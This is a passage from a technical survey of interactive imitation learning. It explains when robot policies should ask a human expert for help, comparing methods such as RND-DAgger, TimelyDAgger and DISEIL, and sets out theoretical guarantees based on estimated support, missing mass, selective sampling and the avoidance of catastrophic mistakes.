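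The interval's width depends on recent expert actions, not on the current state. ConformalDAgger therefore cannot recognise an unfamiliar state when the policy first reaches it, but it can detect that the expert now wants something different in familiar states. Novelty scores and ensembles miss this change because the states and the learned policies stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to put down a cup. After five training episodes, the expert chose a different place for it. The simulated expert also stepped in at random at 20% of steps. When the goal changed, the expert's share of steps rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The ConformalDAgger policy also adapted to the new goal faster. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods did about equally well.

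They then had a real arm wipe a line off a whiteboard, and the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger again requested more help after the switch. Judged by eye, its retrained policy made a clearer zigzag than the SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger policies did. The interface also prompted the expert at random 20% of the time. ConformalDAgger needs expert actions like these, which it did not request, to detect a change, so someone has to be available to provide them.

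### Labels afterwards or a takeover

Once the gate flags a state, it can request a label or a takeover. CRSAIL, like SHIV, collects its labels after each run, which avoids any delay from switching control. But people are poor at labelling actions they are not carrying out.

In the student experiment by Laskey and colleagues, labels given afterwards correlated with the original commands at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm, so they account for only about 36% and 5% of the variation in those commands. Each of the five students labelled just five demonstrations, but the arm figure is still low enough to be worrying. Laskey and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to predict the effect of a command they cannot see carried out. Haste is an unlikely cause, since the labelling interface played the video at half speed and displayed the size of each command.

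The policies trained partly on such corrections also predicted new labels less accurately than those trained only on demonstrations. Their average error was 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1, for moving the arm, and 0.014 radians, compared with 0.009, for rotation. However, each policy was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. The corrected runs contained more awkward positions, so harder states may explain part of the larger errors.

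A program acting as the expert doesn't have this difficulty, and CRSAIL's experiments used one. A human expert probably gives more accurate labels by taking over, but has to be available immediately, and each takeover should be long enough to justify the interruption.

### RND-DAgger and the minimum expert time

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, combine a novelty gate with a minimum length for takeovers. Their method, RND-DAgger, works as follows:

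1. The expert gives some demonstrations. The learner uses them to train a policy and the predictor network for random network distillation.
2. The policy acts until the prediction error exceeds a threshold λ.
3. The expert takes over and keeps control until the error has stayed below λ for W steps in a row.
4. The expert's actions join the training data. After a set number of them, both the policy and the predictor retrain.

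Biré and colleagues call W the *minimum expert time*. Like LazyDAgger's second threshold, it prevents rapid switching when the score hovers around λ.

λ and W were chosen by a search over several values. λ is twice the average error on the training data, recomputed before each new round. W is 30 steps for a racing game, which is 3 seconds at ten decisions a second, and 5 steps for the other two tasks.

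In the racing game, a car had to complete a lap with speed bumps, sharp bends and a pillar just after a ramp. In a maze, a character had to walk from a random starting point to a random goal. The third task was a simulated two-legged runner known as HalfCheetah. Programs served as the experts, and each result is an average over eight training runs:

| Method | Race: success | Race: switches | Maze: success | Maze: switches | Runner: reward | Runner: switches |
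|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.883 | – | 0.367 | – | 2,455 | – |
| DAgger | 0.940 | – | 0.450 | – | 2,343 | – |
| LazyDAgger | 0.939 | 3,437 | 0.575 | 1,238 | 2,314 | 312 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.952 | 2,785 | 0.626 | 2,871 | 2,489 | 1,452 |
| EnsembleDAgger with W | 0.935 | 77 | 0.707 | 2,034 | 2,502 | 315 |
| RND-DAgger without W | – | – | – | – | 2,432 | 1,985 |
| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 368 | 0.717 | 1,214 | 2,490 | 708 |

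In the race, RND-DAgger matched the success of the other interactive methods with far fewer context switches, 368 against 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger. In the maze, it had the highest success rate, 0.717 against 0.626 for EnsembleDAgger.

Much of this improvement seems to come from W rather than the novelty score. Adding W to EnsembleDAgger raised its success in the maze to 0.707, close to RND-DAgger's. Removing W from RND-DAgger nearly tripled the number of switches on the runner, with little effect on the reward. A minimum expert time can also be too long. In the race, EnsembleDAgger with W made only 77 switches because the expert was in control nearly all the time.

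The novelty gate has a clearer advantage in expert time. EnsembleDAgger needs the expert's action at every step for its comparison, so it took 52 minutes of expert time in the race and 86 in the maze, or 30 and 80 with W. RND-DAgger took 28 and 27 minutes. But Biré and colleagues did not test a gate based on ensemble variance alone, which would also leave the expert free between calls.

Even 368 takeovers would be a lot for a person. If each handover takes six seconds in total, switching adds about 37 minutes to the 28 minutes of driving.

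Biré and colleagues also ran the racing game with a human expert. People found it unnatural to supply actions while the policy drove, so the team compared RND-DAgger only with the human-gated HG-DAgger. The policies performed about equally well after a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time. Part of the saving came from running the game faster than normal while the policy drove, which is impossible with a physical robot.

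The method has several limits. The expert has to take control at once, which may be impossible or dangerous in a fast-moving task. Biré and colleagues suggest predicting a request early enough to warn the expert. These tests used short lists of numbers as inputs, such as positions, speeds and distances to walls. A camera image contains more irrelevant variation, which could keep the novelty score high even where the policy has had plenty of training. The score also depends on its settings. On the runner, using smaller networks or including more past states lowered the average reward from 2,490 to about 2,170.

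### When the expert should start

W determines how long a takeover lasts, but the value of the new data also depends on when the takeover starts. Suppose a robot takes 120 steps to complete a task and fails only in the last 40. Then 1,200 expert actions contain 10 demonstrations of the difficult part if the expert takes over at the start, and 30 if the expert takes over at step 80. But an expert who waits until the robot has gone wrong demonstrates how to repair the mistake, and the data may leave out part of the movement the policy needs to learn.

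*TimelyDAgger* tests this on a simulated task in which a robot opens a drawer and picks up an object in an unfamiliar position. An expert program took over at one of six fixed steps, and the policy then trained on the same number of expert actions in each case. The policy succeeded 42% of the time when trained on takeovers at the start and 78% when trained on takeovers at step 80.

TimelyDAgger's score uses the features that a vision-language-action model passes from its vision and language part to the part that generates actions. A program finds the main directions in which these features vary across the demonstrations. The score is the size of the part of the current features that these directions cannot reproduce, much like the residual in the kernel projection method. The initial threshold is a quantile of the highest scores in successful runs, as in the conformal procedure. After each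 takeover, a program adjusts the threshold:

- If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, so the program lowers the threshold.
- If there is no such reversal and the policy would have acted much like the expert, the call probably came too early, so the program raises the threshold.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

The adjustments improve timing but give up any guarantee on false alarms. They also use only runs in which the gate called the expert, so they never lower a threshold that is so high that the robot fails without a call.

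The main experiment covered 15 combinations of a policy and a simulated task, and again gave each method the same number of expert actions. Success rates after retraining averaged 70% with TimelyDAgger, 52% with Diff-DAgger, 49% with complete demonstrations and 47% with takeovers by a program meant to imitate a person. TimelyDAgger had the highest rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. However, the program took over only after signs of failure, and an attentive person might well step in sooner.

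In these tests, the designers created failures by moving, turning or replacing objects, so unfamiliar states and failures largely coincided, which favours any novelty score. CRSAIL's nearest-neighbour distance detected failures almost as well as TimelyDAgger's score (average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.91 against 0.94), but nobody used the distance to time takeovers.

TimelyDAgger also did best on a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that had been moved. The results come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than complete test results.

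### Choosing which failure to correct

A gate that reacts to one state at a time can spend many requests on the same mistake. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, let the policy practise first and then look at all its failures together before asking for anything:

1. A program marks each failed run at the first step where Diff-DAgger's loss stays above its threshold for several steps.
2. It describes that moment with six numbers, covering the object's position and orientation, the distance to the gripper and how far through the run the trouble began.
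3. It groups similar failures. From the largest groups, it picks the one with the most serious failures, giving less weight to groups similar to those it has already corrected.
4. A language model proposes a starting position for a new demonstration. This can be the marked moment of a failed run or a new position based on several failures.
5. A program checks that the robot can reach this position and that the policy cannot already succeed from it.
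6. The expert demonstrates the task from there, and the policy retrains.

After 20 new demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in nine of ten simulated settings and tied for it in the other. The settings were five tasks, each with either camera images or exact positions as input. DISEIL's lead over the best other method in each setting averaged 2.8 percentage points. In the three settings where the number of demonstrations was varied, its lead averaged 9.1 points after 10 demonstrations and 2.8 after 40. Choosing failures carefully therefore seems to matter most when demonstrations are scarce, since a larger number will eventually cover most weaknesses anyway.

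Most of the gain seems to come from grouping the failures. When the program instead chose the single failure with the highest loss, success fell by 4.4 points, while removing any other component lowered it by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Khanal and colleagues treat this as a first indication because it rests on a single test in each of three settings.

The grouping used exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. A person or a program would also have to set up the chosen starting position. The expert was a scripted or trained program on four of the five tasks.

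DISEIL's budget counts demonstrations of any length, while TimelyDAgger's counts expert actions. Starting a demonstration earlier uses more of an action budget but no more of a demonstration budget. DISEIL tends to start demonstrations before an ordinary gate would trigger one, so its lead could shrink if each method received the same amount of the expert's time.

### Trying more reasoning before asking

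A policy can sometimes handle a partly unfamiliar situation if it receives a better description of it. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses a novelty score to decide, before the robot moves, whether the robot should carry out the task, reason about the scene first, or refuse.

The score is the distance from the features of the first image and the instruction to the nearest of three clusters fitted to earlier runs. A small network uses the score to choose between "act", "think" and "abstain". It learns from successful runs labelled "act" and failed runs labelled "abstain". Examples of "think" are scarce, so the designers create them by mixing the features of successful and failed runs. Because the network learns from failures, it estimates the chance of failure as well as unfamiliarity.

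If the choice is "think", the policy's own vision-language model describes the scene and breaks the task into steps. A program adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. The robot goes ahead only if the network now chooses "act", and otherwise refuses. The extra reasoning delays the first action by about 1.6 seconds.

Izzo and colleagues tested two policies on 720 simulated runs each. The system refused 682 of the 1,440 runs, and 641 of these would have failed. Successes also rose by 23 for one policy and 48 for the other. Reasoning cannot account for all of this increase. In one condition, successes rose from 1 run in 30 to 7, although the robot reasoned before acting in only 3 of those runs. The other runs used the policy directly, so chance or some other difference between the tests must have contributed.

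On a real robot arm, success on familiar tasks with unfamiliar objects nearby rose from 37% to 50%. The system refused half of these 30 runs, including 4 that the policy would have completed. On tasks that named unknown objects or had ambiguous instructions, it refused 25 of 30 runs.

A refusal could serve as a request for help, so the expert would handle only the tasks that reasoning did not resolve. Izzo and colleagues did not test this with an expert. Their system also decides only once, before the first action, so it cannot react if a person moves an object halfway through the task or the robot drops it. Asking for help at such moments would still require a gate that runs throughout the task.

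## What estimated support can guarantee

Experiments can show that a gate works on one task, but a promise about other tasks has to rest on stated assumptions. For a gate that calls the expert outside the estimated region, the argument has four premises:

1. Accuracy: the policy acts correctly throughout the estimated region.
2. Boundary: the region does not extend beyond what the demonstrations cover.
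3. Representation: the recorded state contains everything that affects which action is right.
4. Help: outside the region, the expert responds in time and acts correctly.

If all four premises hold, every action is correct. The accuracy premise covers the whole region, but designers measure accuracy only on demonstrated states, so they need the boundary and representation premises to extend that measurement to the states in between.

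### Objections and replies

A familiar state can still be difficult, as when the ring is just above the peg. The best defence of the accuracy premise is that a designer can measure the policy's error on held-out demonstrations. The measured error carries over to the policy's own runs as long as the policy doesn't visit the states it handles badly much more often than the expert did.

Finite data do not determine the edge of the region, which is a problem for the boundary premise. In the example with three states on a line, the edge depended on the bandwidth. Conformal thresholds do not solve this problem, because they limit only false alarms. A region can also be too wide because it includes states at times when no demonstration visited them. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) describes a robot that never leaves its starting position. Every demonstration begins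 there, so the robot stays inside the support for the whole episode.

Kernel estimates converge to the right region as data accumulate. Until then, a designer can choose a narrow region, which leads to more calls to the expert but does not reduce safety. If a robot stays put, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate region for each time step or limiting how often the robot may visit each state. Separate regions take more memory, and each is estimated from fewer demonstrated states.

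Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give an example that challenges the representation premise. A car learns to stop at yellow lights, and its inputs include its own previous action. In the demonstrations, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the policy learns to brake if it has just braked. One mistaken touch of the brake then keeps the car braking, and because the expert often braked too, the situation may resemble the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues argue that if the inputs contain everything that matters, a flexible enough policy would learn the right rule from enough varied data. No amount of data helps if the state omits something that matters, such as a worn tyre.

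The premise that the expert can help when called is doubtful, because a novelty gate calls the expert into states that are missing from the expert's own demonstrations, where the expert may have little practice. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, mention a human driver who may not be confident of the right action in an emergency. But the expert only has to do better than the policy would, and several theorems guarantee only that the system will do nearly as well as the expert. Help that comes too late is a more serious problem, and a designer can only address it by drawing the trusted region narrowly enough that the call comes early.

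### From training error to the policy's own error

The defence of the accuracy premise can be made exact. Let p(s) be the probability of state s in the training distribution, and q(s) the share of time that the policy, with its gate, spends in s. Let e(s) be the probability that the policy errs in s, and ε its average error over the training distribution. Inside the estimated region R, the policy's mistakes take up this share of all steps:

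Σ q(s) e(s) = Σ [q(s) / p(s)] p(s) e(s) ≤ C Σ p(s) e(s) ≤ Cε

All sums are over states in R, and C is the maximum of q(s)/p(s) over those states. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost and the expert handles every state outside R, the cost of a T-step episode is at most uTCε higher than the expert's.

Spencer and colleagues prove the version without a gate, in which C is the largest ratio over all states. With the earlier values of T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 1.5 when C = 5, compared with 10 under the general bound for cloning. The general bound is tighter once C exceeds about 33.

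Coverage alone does not guarantee a low error rate, because the support includes every state with nonzero probability, however small. Suppose state A makes up 99% of the training data and state B 1%, and the policy is always right in A and always wrong in B. Its average error on the training data is 1%. If the policy spends half its time in B when it drives, it errs half the time. The ratio in B is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the bound of 50 × 1% = 50% is exact. A gate based on the support never calls the expert, because both states are in the support. The braking car could be an example, if the expert is rarely stationary on a clear road and the policy gets stuck there.

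R gives more protection if it is a level set, containing only states with p(s) ≥ c. C is then at most 1/c, since q(s) cannot exceed 1. A cut-off of 2% would exclude B, so the gate would call the expert there. But this cut-off ensures only that the error inside R is at most 50ε, so guaranteeing an error below 1% requires an average training error below 0.02%. With continuous states, C is at most the highest density of the policy's own states, divided by c, and nobody knows that density in advance.

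The ratio is infinite in states the expert never visited. Spencer and colleagues argue that if the policy cannot copy the expert perfectly, only more access to the expert can then stop errors from compounding. In these terms, a good gate hands the expert exactly the states with an infinite ratio. For finite ratios, Spencer and colleagues propose methods that use a simulator and the existing demonstrations to correct for the difference between the two distributions. These methods keep error growth linear in T without new labels.

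*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a guarantee for learning from demonstrations using a different measure of coverage. This measure can be much smaller than a worst-case measure multiplied by the episode length. The guarantee assumes that the expert is optimal for the task, but we rarely know whether a human expert is.

The ratio bound replaces the accuracy premise with two numbers, ε and C. Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of ε, but calculating C requires both densities, which are very hard to estimate from camera images. It is easier to skip the bound and label randomly sampled states from inside the region, the same check that would reveal SHIV's missed mistakes. If the policy makes no mistakes on 300 states sampled independently from its own visits to the region, its error rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence, at least until the next retraining.

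### How much the demonstrations leave out

The *missing mass* of a dataset is the total probability of the states that never appear in it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use it in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to analyse a very simple kind of cloning. There are S possible states, the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step, and the policy stores each action that appears in the data. The policy never errs in a state it has stored for that time step, so the accuracy premise holds by construction and all the loss comes from the missing mass.

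A state with probability p is absent from N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and then adds p to the missing mass. Its expected contribution, p(1 − p)ᴺ, is small if the state is likely, because it is almost never absent, or very unlikely, because p is tiny. The contribution is largest when p is close to 1/N, where it is about 0.37/N. The expected missing mass over all S states is therefore at most about 0.37 S/N, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of 4S/(9N). If a track is divided into 900 cells and there are 4,000 demonstrated drives, the expected missing mass is at most 10%.

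Combining this with the T² result for cloning shows that the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows at most in proportion to S T²/N. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound increases by only a factor of log N. A learner given the rules for how actions change the state has a tighter bound, proportional to S T^1.5/N, because it can compute which of its actions lead back to familiar states.

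Without that knowledge, no method beats S T²/N in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert throughout N training episodes. In the example that proves this, any action other than the expert's leads to a dead end, where the learner can learn nothing more for the rest of the episode. The learner therefore learns most by following the expert at every step, which produces only ordinary demonstrations. Li and Zhang's result in favour of queries excludes such dead ends by assuming that the learner can recover from a mistake with little added loss. If one mistake adds at most u, the extra loss is at most about uT log B / n after n labelled states, where B is the number of candidate policies.

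In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the expert is available only during training. A gate that could also call the expert after training would remove the loss if it called in every state missing from the data for that time step, because the system would then always act as the expert would. It would also visit the same states as the expert, so the average share of steps with a call would equal the expected missing mass, which is at most 4S/(9N).

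This is probably the cleanest guarantee for a support-based gate. A designer can check the missing mass by recording new demonstrations and counting how many of their states are absent from the old ones. But the guarantee requires a finite list of states that the gate can recognise. No two camera images are identical, so with exact matching the missing mass of a set of images is always 100%. A practical gate has to treat similar images as the same state, so it again needs the boundary and representation premises.

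### Asking until the best action is clear

In *selective sampling*, the learner asks for a label only if it can't tell from the labels so far which action is best, so it doesn't need to draw a region. Sekhari and colleagues model the expert as noisy. With two actions, the expert chooses "right" with probability (1 + f(x))/2, where f(x) lies between −1 and 1. At f(x) = 0.6, for example, the expert chooses "right" 80% of the time. The expert's *margin* between the two actions is |f(x)|.

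The learner has a class of candidate functions and keeps an estimate of f. For each new state, it computes Δ(x), the largest difference between its estimate and any candidate that still fits the earlier answers well. It asks if the size of the estimate is at most Δ(x):

| Estimate | Δ(x) | Possible values of f(x) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Yes |
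| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 to 1 | Yes |

In the first row, "right" is the better action under every remaining candidate, so an expert's answer could not change the choice. The second row shows a close decision, and the third shows an unfamiliar state. Δ(x) resembles the spread of an ensemble that contains every plausible model, but the rule compares Δ(x) with the margin instead of a fixed threshold. A new tablecloth would therefore not trigger a request if the best action were still clear.

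The guarantee depends on how often the expert is nearly undecided. Let n_ε be the number of decisions where the margin is at most ε, and let K measure how hard the class is to learn (for a finite class, the logarithm of its size). For any ε, the learner's extra mistakes are at most of order

ε n_ε + K/ε,

and its requests are at most of order n_ε + K D/ε². Here D is the *eluder dimension*, which roughly counts how many times a new state can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For linear functions, D is proportional to the number of coordinates. If the margin is never below 0.5, n_0.5 is zero, and neither bound grows with the number of decisions, apart from logarithmic factors. A dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class for which any learner that makes fewer than √n requests in n decisions makes at least about √n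 extra mistakes.

In imitation learning, a bad policy may reach states where the expert is unsure. Sekhari and colleagues prove that small margins weaken the learner's guarantee only in states that the noise-free expert would visit. The guarantee therefore allows an expert driver to be confused in emergencies that good driving avoids, so it assumes much less about when the expert can help. They also prove that with a noisy expert, learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows like 2ᵀ for a task of T steps, or about a million when T = 20. This is probably because a noisy expert seldom finishes a long task without a mistake, so the recordings rarely show the end of the correct path. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their algorithm performed as well as methods that query at every step, with far fewer queries.

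The theorem replaces the accuracy and boundary premises with the assumption that the class of candidates contains the expert's true function. If it does not, every candidate can be wrong while Δ(x) is small, so the learner does not ask the expert. This happened with the three linear steering policies that agreed on the grass. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the expert's policy lies outside the learner's class, even an expert who reveals the long-term value of every queried action does not improve the statistical guarantee. Held-out labels can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it. Computing Δ(x) exactly is impractical for a large neural network. Margins are easier to check, by asking the expert the same question several times. The students who marked their own recorded demonstrations so differently the second time probably had small margins in many states.

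### Limiting the damage of each mistake

A count of mistakes is not very informative if one of them can be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that makes T decisions without restarting. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in state x. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these values, and it should be close to the survival probability of the expert, whom they call a mentor. The learner never observes μ; it sees only the expert's actions when it asks for help.

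Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the expert does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. With π* as the expert's policy, for any two states x and x′,

|μ(x, π*(x)) − μ(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If L is 0.1 per metre, copying what the expert did 0.2 metres away changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any learner whose share of requests tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert never would. They divide the states into small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so a request in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 requests, all in different sections, with L = 1. The learner has to guess in 90% of the sections and makes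 about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice adds an average of 0.0025 percentage points of risk, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result needs a further assumption, that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner gives every candidate policy a weight. At randomly chosen steps it asks the expert, and lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently.
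2. At other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights and takes that candidate's action as a proposal.
3. It looks up the nearest state in which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the expert chose the *proposed action*. If that state is farther away than r, it asks again. Otherwise it carries out the proposal.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance test limits the extra risk of each mistake to Lr. A longer run uses a smaller r, chosen so that both the total extra risk and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks the expert tend to zero as the run length T grows.

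Unlike an ordinary novelty score, the distance test compares actions as well as states. In the narrow bend, the policy proposes to go straight, although the expert has always turned there. The nearest state in which the expert went straight may be far enough away to trigger a call, so the test can catch a mistake in a familiar place.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from safety to performance. The learner's average reward approaches that of an expert who starts in the same state and makes a separate run. This comparison is demanding because a learner that traps itself early is still measured against the expert's separate run, even if it then does as well as the trap allows.

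Both guarantees weaken quickly as the number of coordinates d grows. These are the leading terms of the two safety bounds for a million decisions:

| | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of catastrophe, 2024 algorithm | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Extra risk of catastrophe, 2025 algorithm | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Share of steps with a request, 2024 algorithm | 25% | 84% |
| Share of steps with a request, 2025 algorithm | 10% | 72% |

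The omitted factors would increase the risks further. The logarithm of T alone would multiply them by about 14, so even with two coordinates the bounds guarantee little at this length. They are useful because they show that safety and growing independence are compatible in principle.

Local generalization replaces the representation premise. The 2025 paper illustrates it with spots on an X-ray. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The learner does not need to know this encoding or the value of L, but it does need distances that reflect the encoding, which Plaut and colleagues admit is far from trivial. A designer cannot test the inequality directly because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe. It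 would be a warning sign if the expert acted differently in two nearly identical states, though the difference is harmless if both actions are safe.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives guarantees without using distances. Its agent considers a very broad range of possible environments, in which rewards might be as low as −L (a penalty unrelated to the L above). The agent hands control to an expert when even its best plan has a low expected value. The paper proves that the agent does nearly as well as the best of its experts in the long run, and that the agent's own planning does not cause any given simply describable event before an expert has caused it. These results replace the boundary and representation premises with an assumption about the agent's prior beliefs, and the paper leaves a computable version to future work.

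*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines the effect of replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one. If the two differ by at most b over whole runs, the expected value can be too high by up to (L + 1)b. With L = 9 and b = 0.02, the agent is sure to hand over only if the ideal value is at least 0.2 below the threshold. The paper warns that histories critical to safety may be rare in training, so the average error may be small even when the error on those histories is large, as happened in state B.

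### Stopping when nobody can help

If no expert is available, a system can refuse to act in unfamiliar states. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) assumes a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. The learner can abstain when an input is too far from the familiar ones. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss tends to zero over time, but the bound again grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

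Ainsworth and colleagues use the support to speed up reinforcement learning. When the learner leaves the states that the expert visits, an emergency stop ends the episode with no further reward. The learner then wastes no time exploring places that a good policy would avoid. If the permitted set contains every state that the expert ever visits, the best policy inside it is at least as good as the expert. A designer can shrink the set further at a known price. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss compared with the expert is at most

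T Σ h(s),

where h(s) is the probability that the expert visits s at least once in an episode, and the sum runs over the removed states. If T = 100 and the sum is 0.01, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

Their first test was a slippery grid world, in which a move to the left takes the character left, up or down with equal probability. Removing the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit made learning much faster and barely lowered the final reward. The permitted set also worked well when it came from a mediocre expert. In two continuous tasks, balancing a pendulum and the HalfCheetah runner, they stopped the learner when any coordinate left the range seen in a good policy's runs. Across 48 repetitions, this made learning faster and more consistent. Without the stops, many of the runners flipped over and moved along on their backs.

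This approach needs neither the help premise nor the accuracy premise, because the learner corrects itself through rewards. A designer can estimate h(s) by counting visits, although the theoretical bound on the number of demonstrations needed is very conservative. For a world of 64 states, the theorem requires about 1.5 million expert runs to keep the added loss below 10% of the maximum with 95% confidence, while about ten runs were enough in the grid world. The approach also requires that stopping be safe, which is a harder condition to meet. Stopping is safe in a simulator and usually for a robot arm above a table, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.
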